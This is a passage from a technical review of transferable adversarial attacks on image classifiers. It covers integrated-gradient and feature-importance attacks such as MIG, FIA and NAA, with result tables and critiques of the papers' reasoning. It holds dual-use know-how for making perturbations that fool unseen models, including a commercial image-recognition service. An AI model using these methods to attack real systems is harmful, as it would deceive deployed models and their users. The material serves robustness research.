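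The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet images, six surrogates and eight victims (three convolutional networks and five transformers). The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table compares mean success rates, in percent, with those of the ordinary momentum attack.

| Surrogate | Victims | Momentum | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (transformer) | Convolutional | 51.1 | 81.2 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | Transformers | 68.0 | 89.9 |
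| Inception-v4 (convolutional) | Convolutional | 48.9 | 87.1 |
| Inception-v4 (convolutional) | Transformers | 26.9 | 63.0 |

A momentum attack designed for transformers, which also uses predictions from intermediate blocks, reached 70.3% and 83.1% with DeiT-B as the surrogate. Attacks were still hardest to transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Using one surrogate of each kind helped. MIG averaged 91.4% on seven victim models when it used VGG-19 and the transformer DeiT-S together, compared with 65.8% with VGG-19 alone and 86.5% with DeiT-S alone.

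An ablation on 1,000 images separates the ingredients. These are the success rates, in percent, from DeiT-S to the larger transformer ViT-L:

| Update | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 40.2 | 19.9 |
| Many steps | 52.5 | 62.2 |
| Many steps with momentum | 61.5 | 86.3 |

In a single-step attack, using attributions instead of plain gradients halves the success rate. Attributions help only when the attack recomputes them as the image changes, and they help most with momentum. This shift from harm to benefit occurred with all four surrogates in the ablation. However, the integrated version used 20 gradients at every step and the plain version used one, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the path from the benefit of averaging many gradients.

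### Refining the path

In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared five attacks, each using about six gradients per step. MIG had the lowest mean success rate on all six surrogates. With the transformer Swin-T as the surrogate, MIG averaged 35.7%, while GRA, which uses noisy copies close to the image, averaged 74.5%.

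Their first idea for improving MIG was to average over several baselines, as some explanation methods do. With six arbitrary baselines, the mean success rate fell from 50.8% to 13.6%, and the attack mostly failed even on the surrogate. The cause is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3, its baseline value is 0.7, and the average gradient of the correct class's score is 2. The attribution is −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. This is correct as an attribution, since the pixel lowers the score relative to the brighter baseline. But an attack that steps against the sign of the attribution to lower the score would brighten the pixel, which raises the score. Completeness requires the factor, but here it reverses the attack's step.

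Ren and colleagues therefore require a monotonic path, on which no pixel gets darker between the baseline and the image. To create such baselines, they sort the values of each colour channel, split the sorted list at random and replace every value in a part with the smallest one. The baseline is then never brighter than the image. They also run paths to randomly resized or otherwise transformed copies of the image, and leave out the stretch from each copy back to the image, which need not be monotonic. The complete attack, MuMoDIG, averages the scores over all baselines and copies:

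G(xₜ) = average over transformations T and baselines b of IG(T(xₜ), b)

It then updates the image with momentum and the sign function, as MIG does. The table shows mean success rates as the attack is built up from MIG, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The rates are for 1,000 images, across seven undefended victims and five defences, after ten steps at 16/255.

| Version | Mean success rate (%) |
|---|---|
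| MIG, one straight path from black | 50.8 |
| Six arbitrary baselines | 13.6 |
| One monotonic path | 53.0 |
| Six monotonic paths | 56.4 |
| Transformed copies, all paths kept | 61.6 |
| Transformed copies, monotonic paths only | 73.9 |

MuMoDIG had the highest mean on five of the six surrogates and came second to GRA on the sixth, Swin-T. It also fooled Baidu's commercial image-recognition service on 91 of 100 test images. The next best attack, SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image, succeeded on 87.

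More of the gain came from the transformations than from the path. Starting from one point, one baseline and one transformation, Ren and colleagues increased each number separately to 50. The mean success rate on seven undefended victims rose from 59.2% to 67.9% with more points on the path, to 75.0% with more baselines and to 82.8% with more transformations. Gradients at neighbouring points of a path are very similar because the copies differ only in brightness, so another point adds little information. The final version uses a single point per path, about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the transformed image. With only one point, the scores no longer approximate the integral closely and are not guaranteed to come near to satisfying completeness. If the point were at the end of the path, the method would be an ordinary gradient attack with random transformations, except in how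 it treats pixels that equal their baseline.

### Why a long path might help a short step

An attribution describes the whole path from the baseline to the image, but the attack moves only a short way from the image. With a budget of 16/255, it can move a mid-grey pixel at most an eighth of the way to black, so it could never produce most of the images on the path.

This mismatch can send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the output is x, the brightness of one pixel, up to x = 0.6 and 1.2 − x above that. At x = 0.8 the output is 0.4, so the attribution from black is +0.4, but the gradient is −1. An attack that follows the attribution to lower the output darkens the pixel to 0.74, which raises the output to 0.46. For the function that saturates at 1, the attribution at x = 2 gives a direction where the gradient gives none, but a small step in that direction doesn't change the output.

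In real networks, the sign of the attribution often differs from the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Huang and Kong found that the signs matched for 68% of pixel values with the straight path and 58% with the random one, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Perturbations based on the random path transfer better to other models even though they follow the surrogate's gradient less closely, so their advantage cannot come from a better estimate of that gradient.

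Nevertheless, they also offer an optimisation argument, in which the attribution approximates the gradient. Its proof assumes that in a ReLU network the attribution of one pixel does not depend on the values of the others. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a counterexample. With a black baseline and x₁ = 1, the attribution of x₁ is 0.5 when x₂ = 1 and 0.33 when x₂ = 0.5. The proof does not account for the kink moving along the path as x₂ changes.

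Another explanation is that different networks attend to similar parts of an object, so an attack on those parts should transfer. Huang and Kong, as well as Ma and colleagues, show attribution maps of the same image from several networks, and the maps look alike. But the sign rule moves a pixel in the highlighted region no further than one in the background. Ren and colleagues accordingly argue that for attacks the sign of the gradient matters more than the size of the product that explanation methods display. The attention explanation requires the signs of the attributions to agree better between models than the signs of the gradients do, and similar-looking maps are weak evidence of that. The maps also shift to the background after a successful attack, but this may just reflect the network's loss of confidence in the correct class.

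Ma and colleagues also credit implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that plain gradients have this property too. It therefore cannot explain an advantage over plain gradients. The property also does not apply to a surrogate and a victim, because they compute different functions.

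Smoothing explains the ablation results best. Averaging gradients over many altered copies of the image cancels some of the surrogate's peculiarities and keeps the stable part of the gradient, which other models are more likely to share. Raising the number of points from 20 to 70 left TAIG-S between 33.3% and 33.9% at a budget of 8/255, although the finer approximation of the integral should have helped if the accuracy of the attributions mattered. TAIG-R, where every extra point adds new noise, rose from 53.0% with 20 turning points to 56.9% with 100 and then levelled off. MuMoDIG gained still more from random transformations, which alter the image more than darkening does.

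Smoothing doesn't explain everything, because it should also help a single step, yet the one-step attack with integrated gradients did much worse than the plain one. Perhaps the disagreement with the local slope does more harm in a single long step, while an iterative attack can correct its direction at later steps, but none of these experiments tests this.

### Attack steps as the path

Attribution methods have also borrowed from attacks. The black baseline is an arbitrary choice, and an adversarial image offers an alternative, because it stays close to the original and the model gives it a different label. The AttEXplore method lets the steps of an attack form the path. As described by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, the score of pixel i is

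Aᵢ = Σₜ Δxᵢ(t) · gᵢ(t)

where Δxᵢ(t) is the change to the pixel at step t and gᵢ(t) is the gradient of the loss there. A pixel scores highly if the attack's changes to it did much to raise the loss. With plain gradients and small steps, the scores sum to the total rise in the loss, by the same argument as before. The path usually bends, since the attack changes direction as the gradient changes. It removes the need to pick a baseline picture, but the user now has to pick an attack, a budget and a number of steps.

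AttEXplore++ replaces the gradient with the update direction of whichever transferable attack, such as MIG or GRA, works best for the model. A direction that includes momentum or attributions is not the gradient of the loss, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to sum to the change in the loss.

Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The insertion score tracks the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels are added back to an image, and the deletion score tracks it as they are removed. A good method has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table gives both scores for integrated gradients (IG), AttEXplore (A) and AttEXplore++ (A++).

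| Model | Insertion: IG | A | A++ | Deletion: IG | A | A++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.227 | 0.461 | 0.534 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.112 | 0.412 | 0.438 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| VGG16 | 0.069 | 0.303 | 0.349 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.530 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.175 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.346 | 0.472 | 0.498 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.080 |

AttEXplore++ has better insertion scores than AttEXplore on all five models, but worse deletion scores than both AttEXplore and integrated gradients on all five. Zhu and colleagues give priority to insertion, arguing that a network's adversarial weaknesses can distort the deletion score. Sundararajan and colleagues objected more broadly that images with altered pixels look like nothing in the network's training data, so a fall in the network's score may not be due to the loss of important evidence.

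The 2024 paper concludes that more transferable attacks produce better attributions, but its own comparison of attacks only partly supports this. MIG and GRA score well. SIA transferred better than MIG from every surrogate in the tests by Ren and colleagues, yet it barely differs from the plain iterative attack here, with an insertion score of 0.395 on Inception-v3 compared with 0.406.

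## Feature importance at a single hidden layer

Feature-level attacks are designed to corrupt the feature map at one hidden layer of the surrogate model. The most successful ones first calculate an importance weight for every feature, then change the pixels to lower the weighted sum of the features.

### Why attacks moved away from the output

An attack on a network's output needs only to change the label, and may leave the internal features largely intact. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, showed this using feature inversion, which searches for an image that produces a given set of features. When they inverted the deep features of an image attacked at the output, the result looked remarkably like the inversion of the clean image. Such attacks often changed the label to a similar class or left the original class with a fairly high probability.

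In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) suggested that adversarial images can overfit the surrogate's architecture and features. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from a finished adversarial image and records how it changed the features at one layer. It then alters the image to push the features further in that direction.

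*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018) compared the plain iterative attack with the momentum attack. As the plain attack took more steps on Inception-v3, it distorted the hidden features less, and its images fooled Inception-v4 less often. With momentum, the distortion stayed high. The paper concluded that an attack should maximise this distortion directly. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) also reports that a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally accompanies better transfer. However, momentum changes the whole course of an attack, so the distortion might accompany better transfer without causing it.

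Naseer and colleagues also had a practical reason to base their loss on features. Such a loss needs no labels and isn't tied to classification, so the same attack can be tried on object detectors and segmentation networks built on similar features.

### Three ways to disrupt a feature map

Let f(x) be the feature map of the clean image x, and f(z) that of the image z under attack. The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM), from Naseer and colleagues, maximises the distance between the two:

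‖f(z) − f(x)‖₂

At the start, z equals x and the distance is zero, so there is no useful gradient. NRDM therefore begins with a random step. After that, any change to any feature counts toward the distance, whether it hurts or helps the correct class.

The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), from Ganeshan and colleagues, tries to tell the two kinds of change apart. At each position in the feature map, it averages the clean activations over all channels, the separate grids of activations that make up the map. It assumes that features above this mean support the current label and that features below it do not. It then maximises

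log ‖f(z) below the mean‖₂ − log ‖f(z) above the mean‖₂

which strengthens the weak features and suppresses the strong ones. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that not every high activation supports the prediction, but they found the rule usable in practice.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. It replaces the rule with a weight Δⱼ for each feature, based on the gradient of the correct class's logit, and minimises

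Σⱼ Δⱼ · fⱼ(z)

The perturbation lowers features with positive weights and raises features with negative weights, and the size of each weight determines how much the change matters.

Take four features at the same position, with a mean activation of 1.75:

| Feature | Activation | Effect on the correct logit per unit | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | either way | down | down |
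| B | 3 | −1 | either way | down | up |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | either way | up | down |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | either way | up | up |

Suppose an attack can move each feature by 0.1 and the logit responds linearly. FIA's directions lower the logit by 0.45. FDA's directions lower it by only 0.05, because they move B and C in ways that raise the logit. NRDM's loss is 0.2 for all sixteen combinations of directions, including the one that raises the logit by 0.45.

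FIA must perform best in this comparison because it uses the gradient that determines the result. The surrogate's gradient may not be a good guide to another model, which is why FIA does not use it in its raw form.

### The aggregate gradient

Wang and colleagues argue that a network relies both on features that describe the object, which other networks are likely to use too, and on "noisy" features that happen to help this particular network. The raw gradient mixes the two, and their pictures of it show large values well outside the object.

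To separate them, FIA makes 30 copies of the image and sets each pixel value to zero with a probability of 0.3. Such a mask destroys fine detail but leaves the overall shape and texture. FIA passes every copy through the surrogate, computes the gradient of the correct logit at the chosen layer, and adds up the results:

Δⱼ = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂l(x ⊙ Mₙ)/∂fⱼ

Here l is the logit of the correct class, Mₙ is the nth random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and C is the L2 norm of the sum. The result is the aggregate gradient. The terms build up where the gradient keeps the same sign across the copies and largely cancel where it fluctuates. In FIA, C has no effect on the perturbation, because it scales every weight equally and the momentum update divides by the size of the gradient.

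The attack then minimises the weighted sum in ten momentum steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The weights stay fixed, so FIA needs about 40 gradient computations per image. The pixel-level attack MIG needs 500 because it recomputes its attributions at every step.

Masking half of the values removed too much of the image's structure and sharply lowered the attack's success. A masking rate of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against ordinary networks, but about 0.1 was best against networks trained to resist attacks, and Wang and colleagues used the lower rate for those. A real attacker would have to know in advance which kind of network to expect. Using more copies helped at first, but the benefit levelled off.

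### How much the weights help

Wang and colleagues ran all the attacks on the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest. NRDM, FDA and FIA attacked the same layer. The table gives success rates in percent. The last three columns are averages over the six undefended networks other than the surrogate, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Mean from Inception-v3 | Mean from ResNet-152 | Mean from VGG-16 |
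|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, at the output | 41.6 | 36.7 | 64.6 | 84.4 |
| FDA | 42.4 | 32.7 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| NRDM | 60.3 | 43.9 | 70.2 | 74.2 |
| FIA | 83.5 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 96.0 |

Attacking a hidden layer without weighting its features did not always improve transfer. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, both unweighted methods did worse than the ordinary momentum attack. This counts against the idea that more distortion always means better transfer, especially because Naseer and colleagues recommended VGG-16 for NRDM and the test used their preferred layer. They had found that Inception and ResNet models did not provide enough distortion, yet NRDM beat the momentum attack with both as surrogates in this test.

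The test also made FDA's task harder than Ganeshan and colleagues intended, because it restricted FDA's loss to one layer. They had summed the loss over every non-linear layer in the network.

FIA beat momentum by a very large margin, but momentum is a weak baseline. An output attack that adds random resizing and spreads the noise over small patches reached a 70.5% success rate when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, it slightly beat FIA on Inception-v4, 78.0% to 77.5%. Adding the same transformations to FIA raised its success rate to 87.8% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, so the two approaches complement each other.

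An ablation compared three losses at the same layer. One measured plain distortion, one weighted each feature by the raw gradient of the clean image, and one weighted each feature by the aggregate gradient. The aggregate gradient performed best by a wide margin in every case. The two weighted losses differ only in the averaging, so averaging helps. But Wang and colleagues did not test an output attack that averages its gradients over the same 30 masked copies. Averaging over altered copies also improved pixel-level attacks, so we cannot tell from the ablation how much of FIA's success depends on working at a hidden layer.

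### Which layer

Wang and colleagues found that attacks on middle layers succeeded most often on other models. Their explanation is that early layers extract basic features that do not yet separate the classes, while late layers adapt those features to the network's own way of classifying. Middle layers, in their account, already distinguish objects but are less tied to one architecture.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a related pattern in Inception-v3. Attacks on its deep layers were the most successful against that model itself, but attacks on its middle layers transferred better. This fits the idea that perturbations can overfit to the surrogate's deep layers.

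The attacker still has to find the right layer. Wang and colleagues shortlisted several middle layers for each surrogate and chose among them by results, and their layer comparison measures success on victim models. Choosing a layer this way would require information that an attacker doesn't have in a true transfer attack. Huang and colleagues report finding a nearly optimal layer without any knowledge of the victims, and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), the longer account of ILA, repeats the finding. Both reports concern ILA, so the same selection method might not work as well for attacks with gradient-based weights.

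### Attributing the output to hidden features

Zhang and colleagues argued that FIA's weights suffer from saturation, the problem that integrated gradients address for pixels. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) starts from the share of the output that passes through each hidden feature. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) had introduced this quantity as conductance.

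The derivation begins with the integrated gradients of the pixels, with b as the black baseline image and α running from 0 to 1 as the image brightens from b to x. Every route from the pixels to the output passes through the chosen layer, whose features are y₁, y₂ and so on. The chain rule therefore splits each pixel's gradient among them:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ

Substituting this into the integrated gradients, summed over all pixels, and collecting the terms that contain yⱼ gives that feature's attribution:

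Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ · [Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ] dα

The bracketed term is dyⱼ/dα, the rate at which yⱼ changes as the image brightens. The attribution is therefore the output's sensitivity to the feature times the feature's rate of change, integrated along the path. The attributions of all features sum to F(x) − F(b), so completeness holds at the hidden layer too.

Computed literally, the bracket needs a separate gradient for every feature. Zhang and colleagues put this at nearly a million gradient operations for each point on the path. To avoid the cost, they assume that the two factors in the integral have zero covariance along the path, which means that the sensitivity is not systematically higher or lower where the feature is changing fastest. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages. The average rate of change is simply the feature's total change, so

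Aⱼ ≈ (average of ∂F/∂yⱼ along the path) · (yⱼ(x) − yⱼ(b))

This needs only one gradient computation per point for the whole layer.

### Testing the zero-covariance shortcut

Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that one factor depends on the layers after yⱼ and the other on the layers before it. But both factors change as the image brightens and can easily rise together.

A network with one pixel x, one hidden feature y = x² and the output F = y² shows the problem. The path runs from x = 0 to x = 1, so x = α. The sensitivity ∂F/∂y is 2y = 2α², and the feature changes at a rate of 2α. The true attribution is

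∫₀¹ 2α² · 2α dα = ∫₀¹ 4α³ dα = 1

This is correct, since the output rises from 0 to 1 and the input affects it only through y. The shortcut multiplies the average sensitivity, 2/3, by the total change in y, 1, to get 2/3. The missing 1/3 is the covariance between the sensitivity and the rate of change of y, which the shortcut sets to zero. The covariance is positive because both are small near the baseline and large near the image. The shortcut is exact if either one stays constant along the path.

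Such errors can change the ranking of the features. Suppose the network also has a second hidden feature y₂ = x, and the output is y² + 0.8y₂. The true attributions are 1 and 0.8. The shortcut gives 0.67 and 0.8, so it ranks the second feature above the first.

Conductance can also be computed efficiently without the shortcut. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance equals integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer, along the path that the features themselves take. One can therefore multiply the sensitivity at each point by the change in the feature since the previous point, and add up the products. This uses activations that the network computes anyway. In the one-feature example, four steps are enough to recover the exact value of 1 if each step uses the average of the sensitivities at its two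 ends.

### What NAA optimises

The error matters less to the attack than the derivation suggests, because the attack does not use the attributions as weights. In its standard form, NAA minimises

Σⱼ wⱼ · (yⱼ(z) − yⱼ(b))

where wⱼ is the average sensitivity along the path. The baseline activation yⱼ(b) is a constant, so removing it does not affect the perturbation. What remains is FIA's loss with a different average. FIA averages the gradient over randomly masked copies, and NAA averages it over copies that run from nearly black to the original brightness.

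Zhang and colleagues say FIA uses the gradient at the original input, but this overlooks FIA's masks. FIA's masked copies keep about 70% or more of the pixel values, while NAA's copies range from the original image down to black, so NAA is more likely to reach regions where the network is not saturated. NAA's implementation of the average also follows SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, so noise may explain part of the benefit, as it did for the pixel-level attack TAIG-R.

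They also tried other versions of the loss. One changed the balance between positive and negative attributions, and others applied squares, square roots, logarithms or exponentials to them. Equal balance and no transformation worked best, so the loss is the plain weighted sum above.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that assuming independence between the early and late layers might improve transfer by making the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. Their ablations vary the layer, the number of points and the form of the loss, but none replaces the shortcut with the exact attribution, so the suggestion is untested.

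### Results on defended models, and a noisier path

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA beat FIA by 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points on three other undefended networks and by 8.2 to 14.4 points on five adversarially trained ones. The widest gap was on Inc-v3ens3, an Inception-v3 network trained on adversarial images from several models, where NAA succeeded on 50.5% of the images and FIA on 36.1%.

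Part of this gap probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues ran FIA. In its original test, FIA reached 43.9% on the same network, with the lighter masking meant for defended models. The images differed too, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, reran both attacks to compare them with a new one, the Double Adversarial Neuron Attribution Attack (DANAA). It replaces NAA's straight path from a black image with a path that starts at the original image. Each step moves the pixels slightly according to the sign of the gradient and adds random noise. DANAA keeps the zero-covariance assumption and uses the average of the hidden-layer gradients along this path as its weights.

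The table compares the three series of tests, all with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Test | Victim model | FIA | NAA | DANAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FIA test, 2021 | Inception-v4 | 83.5 | | |
| Original NAA test, 2022 | Inception-v4 | 83.2 | 85.0 | |
| Original DANAA test, 2023 | Inception-v4 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| Original FIA test, 2021 | Inc-v3ens3 | 43.9 | | |
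| Original NAA test, 2022 | Inc-v3ens3 | 36.1 | 50.5 | |
| Original DANAA test, 2023 | Inc-v3ens3 | 43.1 | 49.5 | 55.4 |

The order of the attacks is the same everywhere, although NAA's lead over FIA on the defended network shrinks from 14.4 points to 6.4. On the five adversarially trained networks, DANAA beat NAA by 1.6 to 9.0 points. Reruns of older attacks can be far less consistent. When transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, FDA scored 83.9% in the NAA test and 15.7% in the DANAA test. Developers of new attacks have mostly run the older ones themselves for comparison, and small gains are hard to trust when the reruns differ this much.

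DANAA's settings suggest that its gain comes from noise rather than from the more accurate importance estimate that Jin and colleagues credit. The gradient step has a size of 0.0025, and the noise has a deviation of 0.25. If both are on the same scale, as the update rule implies, the noise is a hundred times larger, and DANAA mostly averages gradients over randomly disturbed copies within the budget. The theory behind the new path is also imprecise, because it equates the total attribution with the output. Attributions along a path that starts at the image can only sum to the change in the output along that path.

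### Weights fixed before the attack

FIA, NAA and DANAA compute their weights first and then keep them fixed. ILA has the same form, except that its weights are the feature changes produced by an earlier attack. In all four, each feature contributes a separate term to the loss, so the effect of changing one feature does not depend on the values of the others.

The loss is linear in the features but not in the pixels. At every step, the attack passes the current image through the surrogate up to the chosen layer, so it accounts for how pixels combine to form features. It replaces the rest of the network with a fixed weighted sum of those features.

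The weights can become outdated as the features change. Suppose the later layers output the larger of two features that are redundant signs of the same object. If the features have values of 3 and 2, the logit is 3, and its gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. An attack that uses these gradients as weights lowers the first feature to 1. Its loss falls by 2, but the logit falls by only 1, because the second feature is now the larger. The second feature still has a weight of 0, so lowering it would not reduce the loss.

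Averaging the gradient over masked copies offers some protection. If masking pushes the first feature below the second in three out of ten copies, the averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the attack targets both features. This might be one reason why the aggregate gradient works better than the raw one. The masked copies roughly show how the network behaves with some of its evidence removed, although the masks, unlike the attack, remove evidence at random.

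The alternative is to update the weights during the attack. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) argues that a fixed map cannot fully represent the features relevant to the class once the image has changed. Its attack recomputes the weights at every step and blends them with those from earlier steps.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, object to fixed directions for another reason. Attacks such as ILA increase the projection of the feature change onto a chosen direction, but the change inevitably drifts away from that direction. With a direction of (1, 0), the feature changes (2, 0) and (2, 5) both have a projection of 2, although the second points mostly along the other axis. They use a single-stage attack to find a change that is both large and in an effective direction.

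### Combining two classes in targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to build up evidence for the target class as well as remove it for the original one. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, work with an earlier method called feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), which uses one aggregate gradient for each purpose. It starts from a finished targeted image and sets the weights to

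Δ = Δ(target class) − 0.2 · Δ(original class)

The attack then maximises the weighted sum of the features for ten steps. It measures the features' importance for the target class on the adversarial image and their importance for the original class on the clean image. The target weights therefore reflect the features after the first attack, but stay fixed during fine-tuning. The normalising constant C matters here because it puts the two maps on the same scale before the subtraction. A feature with a weight of 0.5 for both classes gets a combined weight of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the attack strengthens it even though it also supports the original label.

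Zeng and colleagues also average the successive versions of the image during fine-tuning, because they found that it tends to circle the edge of a favourable region and averaging moves it towards the centre. They mask patches instead of single pixels and smooth the weights. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim model assigned to the target class. The cross-entropy attack minimises the usual training loss for the target class, and the logit attack raises the target's logit directly.

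| Starting attack | Surrogate and victim | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | FFT with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 30.5 | 41.1 | 49.3 | 60.2 |
| Logit | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 69.3 |
| Logit | VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Logit | Robust ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

Fine-tuning helps most when the starting attack is weak. FFT's lead over ILA, which uses no importance map, nearly disappears with the stronger starting attack. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, FFT reduced the success rate for four of the five starting attacks. In these targeted attacks, averaging the images often helped more than the importance weights did.

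For Inception-v3, VGG-16 and the ResNets, the targeted method also attacks a block one stage deeper than FIA does. Perhaps evidence for a specific class only becomes distinct at that depth, but the tests do not compare layers.

### A layer-wide loss may affect only a few channels

An attack whose loss covers a whole layer does not necessarily disturb the whole layer. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined LTP, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations. Its loss is the squared distance between the clean and adversarial feature maps, essentially NRDM's loss applied across a training set. They measured how far the attack moved each of the 512 channels in one VGG-16 layer.

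One channel changed greatly, a few changed moderately, and about 424 (83%) were largely unaffected. Nakka and Alahi then synthesised images that strongly activate each of the eight most affected channels. All eight responded to similar circular textures, and the generated perturbations contained the same circles whatever the input image. The perturbations contain little else that could fool a victim model that does not rely on that texture.

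This finding does not directly apply to FIA or NAA, because they optimise each image separately and give the features signed weights, while LTP uses one generator for all images and no weights. An importance map could spread the disturbance more evenly, or concentrate it on the few features with the largest weights. Nakka and Alahi did not measure FIA or NAA.

Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT) trains a separate generator for each channel, with a loss that covers only that channel. Training all 512 generators in full would take too much compute, so NAT first trains each for 15 minutes on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. It then ranks the generators by how well their images fool a held-out model, DenseNet-121, and trains the best 40 in full. Each channel's importance is therefore measured on another network, and the ranking uses no gradients.

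The table gives the average percentage of images whose label changed, with a budget of 10/255. The hybrid group also contains some efficient convolutional networks.

| Victim models | LTP | NAT, best-ranked channel | NAT, ten channels tried in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 |
| 7 transformers | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 |
| 18 hybrids | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 |

The last column counts an image as fooled if any of ten perturbed versions succeeds, so the attacker may need up to ten queries to the victim model, while LTP is scored on one attempt. The middle column is therefore the fair comparison. Each perturbation there comes from a loss on a single channel, so the gain comes from choosing a channel that is also important in other networks, not from a loss that covers more of the layer.

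The held-out model, DenseNet-121, is also one of the 16 convolutional victims, but this seems to have made little difference. With 40 attempts, the success rate on the convolutional networks was 96.2% when Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators using DenseNet-121 and 95.6% when they used only the surrogate, VGG-16. One channel's generator was the best of the 40 on 23 of the 41 victims. The best generators for the other 18 came from several channels, so even a ranking based on measured transfer depends partly on the victim.

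## Combining importance from several layers and criteria

An importance map of one hidden layer leaves out what the other layers contribute, such as edges and textures in early layers and evidence for particular classes in late ones. FIA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, uses a middle layer as a compromise.

An attack on one layer also has no direct control over the layers after it. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) start from this problem for targeted attacks in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*. At the hidden layer whose attacks transferred best, the class evidence correlated only weakly with the surrogate's output, so an image could resemble the target class at that layer without even the surrogate classifying it as that class.

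### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM is a common way to turn one layer into a map for one class. Let Aᵏ be the layer's channel k, a grid of u × v activations, and let g be the logit of the class. Each channel gets a single weight, the average of the gradient over all positions:

αₖ = (1/uv) · Σᵢⱼ ∂g/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

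J(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ)

With two channels weighted 2 and −1, a position with activations of 3 and 1 scores 5, and one with activations of 1 and 4 scores −2, which the map shows as 0. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, this layer's output is a 7 × 7 grid, so each value covers a 32 × 32 pixel square of a 224 × 224 image. The network then averages each channel over all positions and multiplies the averages by the class's weights. The gradient is therefore the same at every position of a channel, and Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. Before Grad-CAM applies its ReLU, the values of the map add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant.

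Earlier layers have finer grids and so give sharper locations, but their channel weights are less reliable because each weight averages the gradient over all positions. A channel that detects vertical stripes might raise the "zebra" score on the animal and lower it in the background. If its gradient is +1 at half of the positions and −1 at the other half, its weight is zero and the channel disappears from the map, even though the output depends on it at every position.

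FIA avoids this cancellation by keeping a separate weight for every position. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack that instead treats a whole channel as a single feature detector and weights it by the averaged gradient, as Grad-CAM does.

### Four ways to combine layers

Attacks on several layers are older than importance weights. According to the survey, a 2018 attack already added the change in the features at a set of layers to the ordinary classification loss. Since then, researchers have combined layers in four main ways:

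- Summing losses. The attack computes a loss at each layer and follows the gradient of the total at every step.
- Attacking in stages. The attack takes some steps using one layer's loss, then switches to another layer.
- Averaging maps. The attacker resizes the map from each layer to the same grid and averages them, which gives one map instead of a combined loss.
- Multiplying attention matrices. In a transformer, the product of the layers' matrices traces how information from each image patch reaches the output.

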